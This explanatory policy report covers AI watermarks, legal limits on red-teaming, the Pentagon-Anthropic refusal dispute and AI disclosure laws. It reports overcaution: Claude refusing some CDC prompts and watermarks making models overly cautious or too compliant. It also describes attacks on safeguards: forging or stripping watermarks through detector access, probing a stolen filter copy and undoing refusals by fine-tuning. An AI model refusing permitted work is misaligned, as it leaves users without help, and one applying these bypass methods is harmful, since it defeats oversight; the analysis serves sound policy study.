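Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photo. A company signs metadata with a private key that only the company holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the metadata or the picture, the signature is no longer valid. This makes signed metadata hard to forge, but it is easily lost because a screenshot creates a new file without it.

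A watermark is part of the content. Google's SynthID, the most widely used, changes pixels or sound frequencies in ways that people cannot perceive but a detector can identify. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* notes that the mark survives screenshots, resizing and compression. Since May 2026, OpenAI has added both SynthID and signed metadata to its images, so an image that loses one may still carry the other.

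A watermark in text has to affect the choice of words, since there are no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several good candidates for the next. In a method that University of Maryland researchers published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding text determine a favoured set of tokens at each step, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose from that set. The result looks like ordinary prose to a reader, but a detector with the key can reconstruct the favoured sets and count how many tokens belong to them.

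If the favoured set covers a share γ of the vocabulary, then about γ*T* of the *T* tokens in an unmarked text should fall in it by chance. For a text in which *g* tokens do, the standard test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the excess over what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of a random deviation. In a text of 200 tokens, with a favoured set that covers half the vocabulary, chance would put about 100 tokens in the set. If the detector counts 130, the excess is 30, the typical deviation is about 7.1, and *z* is about 4.2. An unmarked text would score this high about once in 75,000 times if its tokens behaved like independent coin tosses. Real text repeats phrases, so false positives can be more common than this.

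Watermarks are much easier to detect in longer texts. If 65% of the tokens are in the favoured set, as in this example, a 40-token text has a *z* of only 1.9, which about one in 25 unmarked texts would reach. A 400-token text has a *z* of 6, which only about one in a billion unmarked texts would reach. The EU code accordingly requires watermarks only in texts longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

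Anthropic's watermark for its Claude models also uses a secret key to choose between equally natural ways of continuing a sentence, according to The Free Press Journal. Android Authority reports that the mark is weaker in factual passages, where the model has fewer ways to say the same thing. The key can be used only to estimate the likelihood that Claude partly wrote a text. It cannot show that a person or another company's AI wrote it.

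Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* explains that Anthropic marks the output of new models worldwide because it cannot reliably limit the change to Europe. American limits on encryption exports had also affected customers whom the law did not cover. Some critics argue that any interference with a model's word choice must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who led the drafting of the code's rules on marking, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. She is defending her own work, but a watermark that only affects the choice between equally good words should indeed reduce quality very little.

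### The conflict over public detectors

The argument for a public detector is that a watermark only its maker can read is of little use to a voter who sees a suspicious video the night before an election. Journalists and people whose faces appear in fake pictures also need a detector, and outsiders can use one to check a company's statements about its own products.

Researchers have found that access to a watermark detector can help people remove or forge the watermark, which is the argument against providing that access. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the code, which requires good security where uncontrolled access to a detector "may compromise the security of the underlying marking techniques".

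How serious this is depends partly on the form of the detector. The code lets a company publish a specification, distribute software or run an online service. With an online service, the company can keep its key on its own machines, count each user's queries and close suspicious accounts. A company that distributes the detector as software cannot limit how often people use it, and a watermark that relies on a secret key is then harder to protect. The law leaves this choice to the company. Signed metadata avoids this problem because the public key used to check a signature cannot be used to make one.

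Google offers its SynthID detector as an online service, which it opened to the public on October 6, 2026, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Anyone who signs in can upload images, videos or sound files, up to a daily limit. The terms forbid automated bulk checks. Google deletes each upload after the check but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours, which could help it notice someone submitting many versions of the same file.

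The EU code allows limits of this kind and encourages companies to restrict the number of queries. But companies must give regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups free access with no limit on volume. These groups have the best reasons to check a lot of content, but the list is long, and an intruder who took over one of their accounts could make unlimited queries. A company would have to verify these users and watch for unusual activity, even though it may keep only minimal records of what they check.

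The code lets companies reserve text detectors for verified experts as long as these remain less reliable than detectors for other content. A teacher may therefore get access through a school while a parent does not. This restriction gives forgers less feedback and means fewer people misread a weak result.

California's law also lets a company place reasonable limits on access to its tool to deal with demonstrable security risks to its AI system. The word "demonstrable" could cause trouble if officials took it to require proof that an attack had already happened. The law also requires a company to let other software use the tool, so the company has to control automated queries rather than ban them.

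### Whether companies can replace a broken watermark

None of the three laws requires a company to publish a secret watermark key. The EU code requires companies to keep their private signing keys confidential, except where a system runs on the user's own device and cannot protect the key. The rules therefore avoid the worst flaw of the export limits, which weakened the keys themselves.

They also leave room for better techniques. Under the code, a company can switch to another kind of mark, or use one mark instead of two, if it proves that the new method is at least as good. Officials have not yet recognised any standard tests for this, so a company can rely on its own documented tests, which regulators can review. California requires a mark that is hard to remove but does not prescribe a method. China's mandatory national standard is more rigid because it fixes the metadata format, and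 a company that wanted a different format would have to wait for the government to revise the standard.

A company that replaces its detector under the EU code must make sure that the new one can still read content marked under the old scheme. This is sensible, since every picture made before the change would otherwise appear unmarked. But if people have learned to forge the old mark, a detector that still accepts it will also accept new forgeries. Web servers kept export-grade encryption for similar compatibility reasons, long after the law stopped requiring it.

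A company can reduce this risk without breaking the rule by having its detector report which version of the mark it found and warn users if forgers can now imitate that version. The code requires detectors to distinguish between results from metadata and from watermarks, and lets companies add further details. It does not require a warning about broken schemes, though adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

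The pressure to keep old schemes may grow as detectors spread. By February 2, 2027, signatories have to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a readable sign in the content that shows which detector to use. Bontcheva and colleagues require that this not make the other watermarks less robust. But once platforms, browsers and newsrooms have built a scheme into their systems, many organisations will have to cooperate to replace it, and the old scheme will probably last until the slowest of them switches.

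### False alarms and forged marks

A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human-written texts. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common marked text is. Suppose the detector also catches 90% of marked texts. If there are 100,000 marked texts alongside the million human ones, it flags 90,000 correctly and 10,000 wrongly, so one flag in ten is a mistake. If there are only 10,000 marked texts, it flags 9,000 correctly and 10,000 wrongly, so a university that punished students based on these flags would be wrong more often than right.

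If the company requires stronger evidence before flagging a text, its detector will miss more watermarked texts. The table continues the 200-token example and assumes the watermark puts 65% of tokens in the favoured set on average.

| Favoured tokens needed for a flag | False alarms per million human texts | Marked texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | about 9,700 | 2% |
| 124 | about 420 | 17% |
| 130 | about 13 | 47% |

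The strictest threshold is clearly better for accusations against individuals, even though it misses nearly half of the marked texts. A researcher estimating how much of a website is AI-generated could use the loosest threshold and correct for the errors. The EU code requires companies to measure their error rates but sets no maximum.

Google has not published error rates for its public detector. Its researchers reported in 2025 that a version of the image watermark for partner companies caught 99.72% of marked images after the worst alterations they tried, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method caught 83.37%. Rijo points out that Google ran these tests itself and that they do not describe the public detector. Google says people make about a million checks a day. If the public detector's false alarm rate were 0.1% and most of those files were unmarked, it would raise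 nearly 1,000 false alarms a day.

Some apparent false alarms have already reached the news. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Their denials do not rule out AI editing by the politicians' staff, but Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results were wrong.

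Errors also arose when people asked Google's Gemini chatbot to run the check. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) tested an image the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI in the image, but in a third test reported that Google's AI had not made it. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini appeared to mix up results within a single chat, producing both false alarms and misses. The watermark may have been sound in these cases, since a chatbot can misreport a correct result. A separate detector that shows its result directly avoids that risk.

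Even when a watermark is detected correctly, readers can wrongly take it as proof that a machine did the thinking behind a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press officer who writes a statement and has Claude tidy or translate it could end up with an AI mark on it. The Act may not require the mark in that case, because it has an exception for standard editing, but the watermark is in whatever words the model produces.

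Someone could also add a forged AI watermark to a genuine photograph of a crime and persuade people that it was fake. *Mapping AI Policy* describes a related effect, the "liar's dividend", in which people who expect fakes everywhere more readily dismiss authentic material. Without watermarks, a liar can only assert that a photo is AI-made, but a forged one would let them cite an official detector's result as evidence. This harm would not exist without watermarks, and it is worse if courts and platforms treat a detector's result as conclusive.

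### What an imperfect mark still catches

Watermarks can be useful even if they don't stop determined forgers, because many people who spread fakes use a popular app and don't try to hide it. In the summer of 2026, after Senator Mitch McConnell had been in hospital, a fabricated image of him spread across several platforms. People shared screenshots of it, which would have removed any metadata, but the SynthID watermark survived and exposed the hoax.

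One case does not show how often this happens. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, and people had used the check in its Gemini app 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked items. Most fakes probably spread without anyone checking them. Automatic checks by platforms would reach many more people than a website that users have to visit, and the EU code encourages companies to help platforms build in these checks.

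A missing watermark is weak evidence that content was made without AI. Google's public detector recognises content from only four companies, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and heavy editing can damage the watermark. People can also use models that add no watermark, including open models on their own computers. As more mainstream tools add watermarks, viewers may assume that a picture without one is real, which would help anyone who uses a tool that doesn't add them. Clear wording can limit this mistake. For example, Google tells users that a negative result does not rule out AI.

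It is too early to judge compliance. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises that models released in the EU from August 2, 2026 will mark their output from launch, but the deadline for older systems passed only on December 2.

### Effects on other safeguards

Removing the watermark from a picture does not weaken the refusals or filters of the model that made it, or make the model's weights easier to steal. Breaking an export-grade key, by contrast, exposed everything the key protected. Losing a watermark mostly leaves viewers where they were before the rule, with no easy way to tell where the picture came from.

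A failure of the mark could spread to any other protections that depend on it. A platform that detected deepfakes only by their watermarks would miss any without one. If a company signed both its metadata and its software updates with the same private key, a leak of that key would put both at risk. No labelling law requires either practice.

Text watermarks raise another concern because they affect how a model picks its words, even when they work as intended. In 2025 Apurv Verma and colleagues tested two watermarking methods on four language models and found that a watermark could make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, or so cautious that it became less useful. Generating a few watermarked answers and keeping the one that a separate scoring model rated best largely restored the original behaviour, but required more computing. Anthropic says its watermark has no practical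 effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers. The EU code requires companies to test how well their marks work, but not whether the marks change what their models refuse to do.

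## Legal limits on testing AI safeguards and on what models may refuse, 2013 to 2026

Developers find many of the flaws in a safeguard by trying to defeat it, or by letting outsiders try. Laws against spyware, child abuse images, hacking and piracy can hinder this testing, although legislators wrote them for other reasons. A rule that stops an AI model from refusing requests would limit the safeguard itself, much as the encryption export rules limited the length of keys. The US government came close to imposing such a rule in 2026.

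### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In December 2013 its members added tools for "intrusion software" to the control list because European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

The controls defined intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They covered the tools for creating, delivering and operating such software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

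Security researchers objected that the wording of the controls described much of their own work. Someone who finds a flaw usually has to explain to the manufacturer how an attacker could exploit it, and often sends code that demonstrates this. Published information was exempt, but researchers normally tell the manufacturer privately first, so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. The controls could therefore require a licence for private disclosure, which is the more responsible kind.

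In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules, which required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Officials replied that they did not intend to restrict the reporting of flaws, but companies had to follow the text. That September, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how to comply with Japan's version. Researchers at the contest would have revealed flaws for manufacturers to fix. The withdrawal is the clearest known case of the controls stopping a test. Nobody has traced an attack to a flaw that the controls kept hidden.

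The Commerce Department dropped its draft rule on intrusion software, and the United States asked the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to renegotiate the controls. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The American rules didn't take effect until March 2022, so American researchers never had to work under the original wording. Those rules include a broad exception for security work, though some exports to governments such as China's and Russia's still need a licence. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals is probably not intrusion software, so the controls matter to AI testing mainly as a precedent.

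### Testing for child abuse imagery

Testers normally check whether a model refuses a harmful request by sending it that request. If the request is for child abuse imagery and the safeguard fails, the tester has made an illegal image. British law allows a defence of "legitimate reason" for possessing such an image, but not for making one, and it treats realistic computer-generated images like photographs. American federal law has no exception for safety testing. It offers a defence to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them, which is little help to a company testing a model systematically.

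Developers therefore rely on indirect checks. They can compare training images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material without anyone having to look at the images. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University used this method on LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. With help from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, he confirmed more than 1,000 abuse images. But a clean dataset doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a model may be able to produce abuse images by combining what it learned from separate, legal pictures. In 2024 several leading AI companies promised to test their models for this ability "within the bounds of law", but the legal limits on such testing remained.

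In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment lets ministers authorise testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations, to check whether models can produce abuse images. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government promised to consult experts on how to keep the tests secure and protect the testers.

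A general exception would give offenders an excuse, and a successful test creates material that a thief might want, so there are good reasons to authorise particular testers instead. But independent researchers without authorisation still can't check a company's claims.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, recorded 426 reports of AI-made material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. The problem is growing, but these figures don't measure how much of it testing would have prevented. Offenders can run open models on their own computers and remove the safeguards. Some companies also neglect tests that are already legal. In January 2026, users of the social network X used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok also did this with photos of adults, so its developer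 could have found the weakness lawfully by testing it on photos of consenting adults.

### Legal risks for outside testers

Testers invited by a company have its permission. Others face uncertainty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that misusing information one is entitled to obtain does not by itself violate the Act. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can limit access or whether the limit must be technical. An AI tester usually has a valid account and types ordinary text, but the terms of service may forbid attempts to get around safeguards.

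In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration can change it. It also refers to security flaws, a term that may not include a chatbot's biased or dangerous answers.

Another concern is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one already covers security research. In 2024 researchers asked for another to cover tests of AI models for bias and other harmful output. The librarian refused on the advice of the Copyright Office, which had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to close accounts,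 and not from section 1201. That conclusion makes a copyright suit less likely, but an exemption would not have limited the companies' control.

For people who test AI models, losing an account is a more immediate danger than being sued. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen's accounts after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith testers, and that testers be protected from unfair account suspensions. More than 350 researchers and others signed a letter in support. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for companies, published a standard promise not to sue that AI developers can adopt.

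Companies reasonably object that a tester's requests look just like a criminal's, and that hesitating to close accounts may let real misuse continue. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or that companies let suspended users appeal. Either would help known researchers more than newcomers. The evidence that legal risk discourages testing comes largely from researchers' own reports, and there is no way to count the flaws missed because people decided not to test.

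### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

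On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions on lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

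Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
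| Ruling | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld, 2 to 1, on September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The appeals court in Washington found no retaliation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

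The department can therefore still keep Claude out of its supply chain. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

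### Contract terms and trained refusals

Anthropic's two restrictions were promises in a contract and did not make Claude refuse anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three kinds of protection in the commercial version of Claude, which are weaker or work differently in Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies.

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
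|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Users agree not to use Claude for certain purposes | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Training | Teaches the model to follow human values and intentions | Tailored to government work |

If a customer breaks a usage policy, the supplier can sue or end the contract, but the model will still do the work. A trained refusal stops the model from answering even if the contract allows the request, and the supplier may have to retrain the model to remove the refusal. In 2025, for example, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although no contract dispute was involved. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

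A supplier can also accept "all lawful uses" and keep its technical safeguards. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and said it would retain control of the safeguards around its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors, meaning secret access for the supplier rather than the government. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. A deployed model does not change by itself, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the department tests each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

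The appeals court also considered future versions of Claude. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new model, and that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it fails. The majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, refusal training could count as a supply chain risk even if the supplier is open about it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion and deception, and does not include honest enforcement of limits that the government dislikes.

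### Who should decide what is lawful

The government argues mainly on democratic grounds that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a software company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said it would not supply Claude for uses it considered unsafe.

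The restrictions also face a practical objection, because a commander might not have time to ask Anthropic for an exception. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the department call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the two restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, objects to the uncertainty when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". The appeals court shared this concern and warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas had said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

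Anthropic answered that lawful uses can still be unsafe. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The law leaves much to the department's discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. The main rules on autonomous weapons are in a department directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a person's approval of each attack. The department can change the directive as long as it notifies Congress within 30 days.

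The democratic argument strongly supports letting the government choose a different supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not justify also punishing a company for refusing. Congress could settle much of the dispute by deciding which uses to forbid, and a company's private terms would then matter less.

### Purchasing terms for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a broader rule in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let agencies use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". This would have been closer to a strength limit than the Defense Department's contract language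 was, because it applied to the system's behaviour.

But the draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) concludes that the draft would have affected filters and other guardrails that work while the model is running. It is unclear whether a supplier would have broken the rule if its model refused because of its training. The draft would also have supported safeguards by requiring suppliers to report within seven days any change that materially reduced safety guardrails affecting lawful use, and by allowing agencies to run their own safety tests.

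GSA removed both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals from its June draft, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. That draft limited agencies to the purposes in their contracts and to commercially available features. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on October 1 that GSA had since issued a clause for new contracts ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause included changes that industry groups had requested and was due to take effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

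### Whether weaker refusals would spread

There is no public evidence that the Defense Department's demand or GSA's draft has created a weakness that outsiders can exploit. Deleting a sentence from a contract does not change the model. If the department used Claude for mass surveillance, the people it watched might be harmed, but criminals and foreign spies would not gain a new way to break into any system.

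A rule that made suppliers remove trained refusals would be riskier. Further training on a few harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, and in 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that even training on harmless data somewhat weakened the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Removing one refusal for a government customer could therefore accidentally weaken others. Later models and more careful training may reduce this effect. GSA's draft avoided it by not requiring retraining.

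A model with weaker safeguards would have to reach someone who could misuse it before it caused harm. Anthropic already maintains a separate government edition, so its ordinary customers keep the stronger safeguards. A smaller company might prefer to sell everyone a single model with fewer refusals, as many software companies did with export-grade encryption. Intruders would still have reason to target a separate edition, because they could get a model with fewer refusals by stealing its weights or taking over a government account.

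Suppliers may also decide in advance to impose fewer limits. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Hegseth told the company that none of the department's many other suppliers had raised such concerns. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

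## Rules that make AI developers disclose models and safeguards, 2025 to 2027

A disclosure rule could show attackers how a safeguard works, although it doesn't limit what the safeguard may do, unlike a contract term that forbids refusals. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish how they manage their models' dangerous abilities. The European Union has a voluntary code under which developers publish less but tell a regulator much more. All three laws and the code let developers withhold some details from the public.

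### What the state laws make public

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois later adopted much of its wording. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with less computing is outside all three laws, even if it is just as capable. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions.

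The laws deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model might do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

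A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers an ability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it responds to incidents. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this.

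New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's law requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" each topic, whereas the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them. New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out, so it could ask for more detail later. The law firm adds that both states' laws could conflict with President Trump's order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

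New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Violations include failing to follow the developer's own published framework. This gives its promises some force, but also gives companies a reason to promise little and use vague wording.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits and some other duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may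 not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor can read the unredacted version of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises, and can restrict note-taking and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also get the redacted copy, so the private auditor sees more than the government does.

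### What goes only to officials and business customers

About every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws. The official reporting forms require little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, so they would give a thief few technical details. New York's exemption for the summaries of internal risk refers to section 1421 of the law, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error that someone requesting the records might try to use.

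The EU code is much more demanding. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), these companies give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. They can redact it only where national security law requires. The office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the company provides an interim version immediately.

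On request, the office can also get detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, the tests and their results, and the safeguards. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A company can remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which covers a wider range of general-purpose models, has companies give documentation to the AI Office on request and part of it to businesses that build products on the model. It encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation but does not require them to. These businesses have to respect confidentiality, but there may be thousands of them, so the information they receive is more likely to leak than a filing with the regulator.

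| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Framework and risk summaries | Framework and risk summaries | The same, plus a redacted audit report | A summary, where necessary |
| Authorities | Summaries of internal risk, incident reports | Summaries of internal risk, incident reports, main owners | Summaries of internal risk, incident reports, redacted audit report | Full Model Report, incident reports, further details on request |
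| Outsider who routinely sees unredacted documents | None | None | Auditor, from 2028 | AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In all three states, a developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Which details would help an attacker

A content filter, unlike a good cipher, can weaken once its design is known, because an attacker can then look for its mistakes without the developer noticing.

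Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in a hundred, and the developer closes an account after 20 blocked requests. If each attempt is independent, an attacker has about an 18% chance of getting a request through before losing the account. With an exact copy of the filter, the attacker could test 500 requests in private and have a better than 99% chance of finding one it misses. Keeping the filter secret therefore improves security, because it forces the attacker to practise where the developer can watch. Even if a request gets past the filter, the model might refuse it, or monitoring might catch the attacker later.

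None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to publish a filter's exact scoring rule, its source code or the model's weights. What they do make public is much less useful to an attacker:

| Information | Who must receive it | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Public | Very little; they show when a company adds safeguards, not how to get past them |
| Summaries of risk assessments | Public | Some help in choosing which model to misuse |
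| How the company protects unreleased weights | Public, in the three states | Little in outline, but more if it names specific systems or gaps |
| Detailed description of safeguards | AI Office, on request | Considerable |
| How someone got past a safeguard in a serious incident | AI Office | High until the developer fixes the flaw |

Even the help in choosing a model is modest, because outside testers such as FAR.AI already publish better information, although no law requires it.

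The description of weight security needs more care than any other public disclosure. A company can say that it limits access to the weights and tests its defences, without naming the software it uses or the weaknesses it has yet to fix. The laws allow redactions for cybersecurity, so a company that publishes a detailed account of its defences is mostly responsible for the resulting risk.

The most sensitive document is probably the EU's final report on a serious incident. It has to explain the cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and how anyone got around the safeguards, so a stolen copy could serve as instructions for repeating the incident. The timing reduces this danger, because the first report can leave out the cause and the final one is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. However, interim reports must add details as they become available,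 and a method that no longer works on one model may still work on another.

The AI Office will therefore hold unredacted reports on many of the world's leading models, which makes it an attractive target, like a store of escrowed encryption keys. Governments do not always protect such collections, as the theft of American federal personnel records showed. Unlike someone with a stolen key, who can read messages immediately, someone with a stolen Model Report still has to attack the model. But some of the contents would interest a foreign government or a rival company that had no plans to misuse a chatbot. For example, the code lists new architectures and training methods that make models substantially more efficient among the things a report may include.

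Illinois reduces this danger by having the auditor read the documents where the developer keeps them. If the auditor takes no copies, there is no second collection to steal. However, officials have to trust one private firm's reading of material they have not seen.

It is hard to tell whether anyone has used a disclosure required by these rules to attack a model, because someone who reads a public document and later gets past a safeguard leaves nothing to connect the two. There has also been little time to gather evidence: as of early December 2026, California's was the only one of the three state laws in force, and its first public summary of incidents was not due until 2027. For now, the danger has to be judged mainly from what the documents contain.

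### The case for publishing

Secrecy also has a drawback. It kept buyers of TETRA radios from learning how short TEA1's effective key was, though ETSI could have disclosed the effective key length without revealing the rest of the design.

AI developers can make the same distinction. A company could report that expert testers needed three hours to get past its safeguards against help with biological weapons, without publishing the testers' prompts. A hospital or government department choosing between models could use that figure. An attacker would learn roughly how much work to expect, but would still have to find a way past the safeguards.

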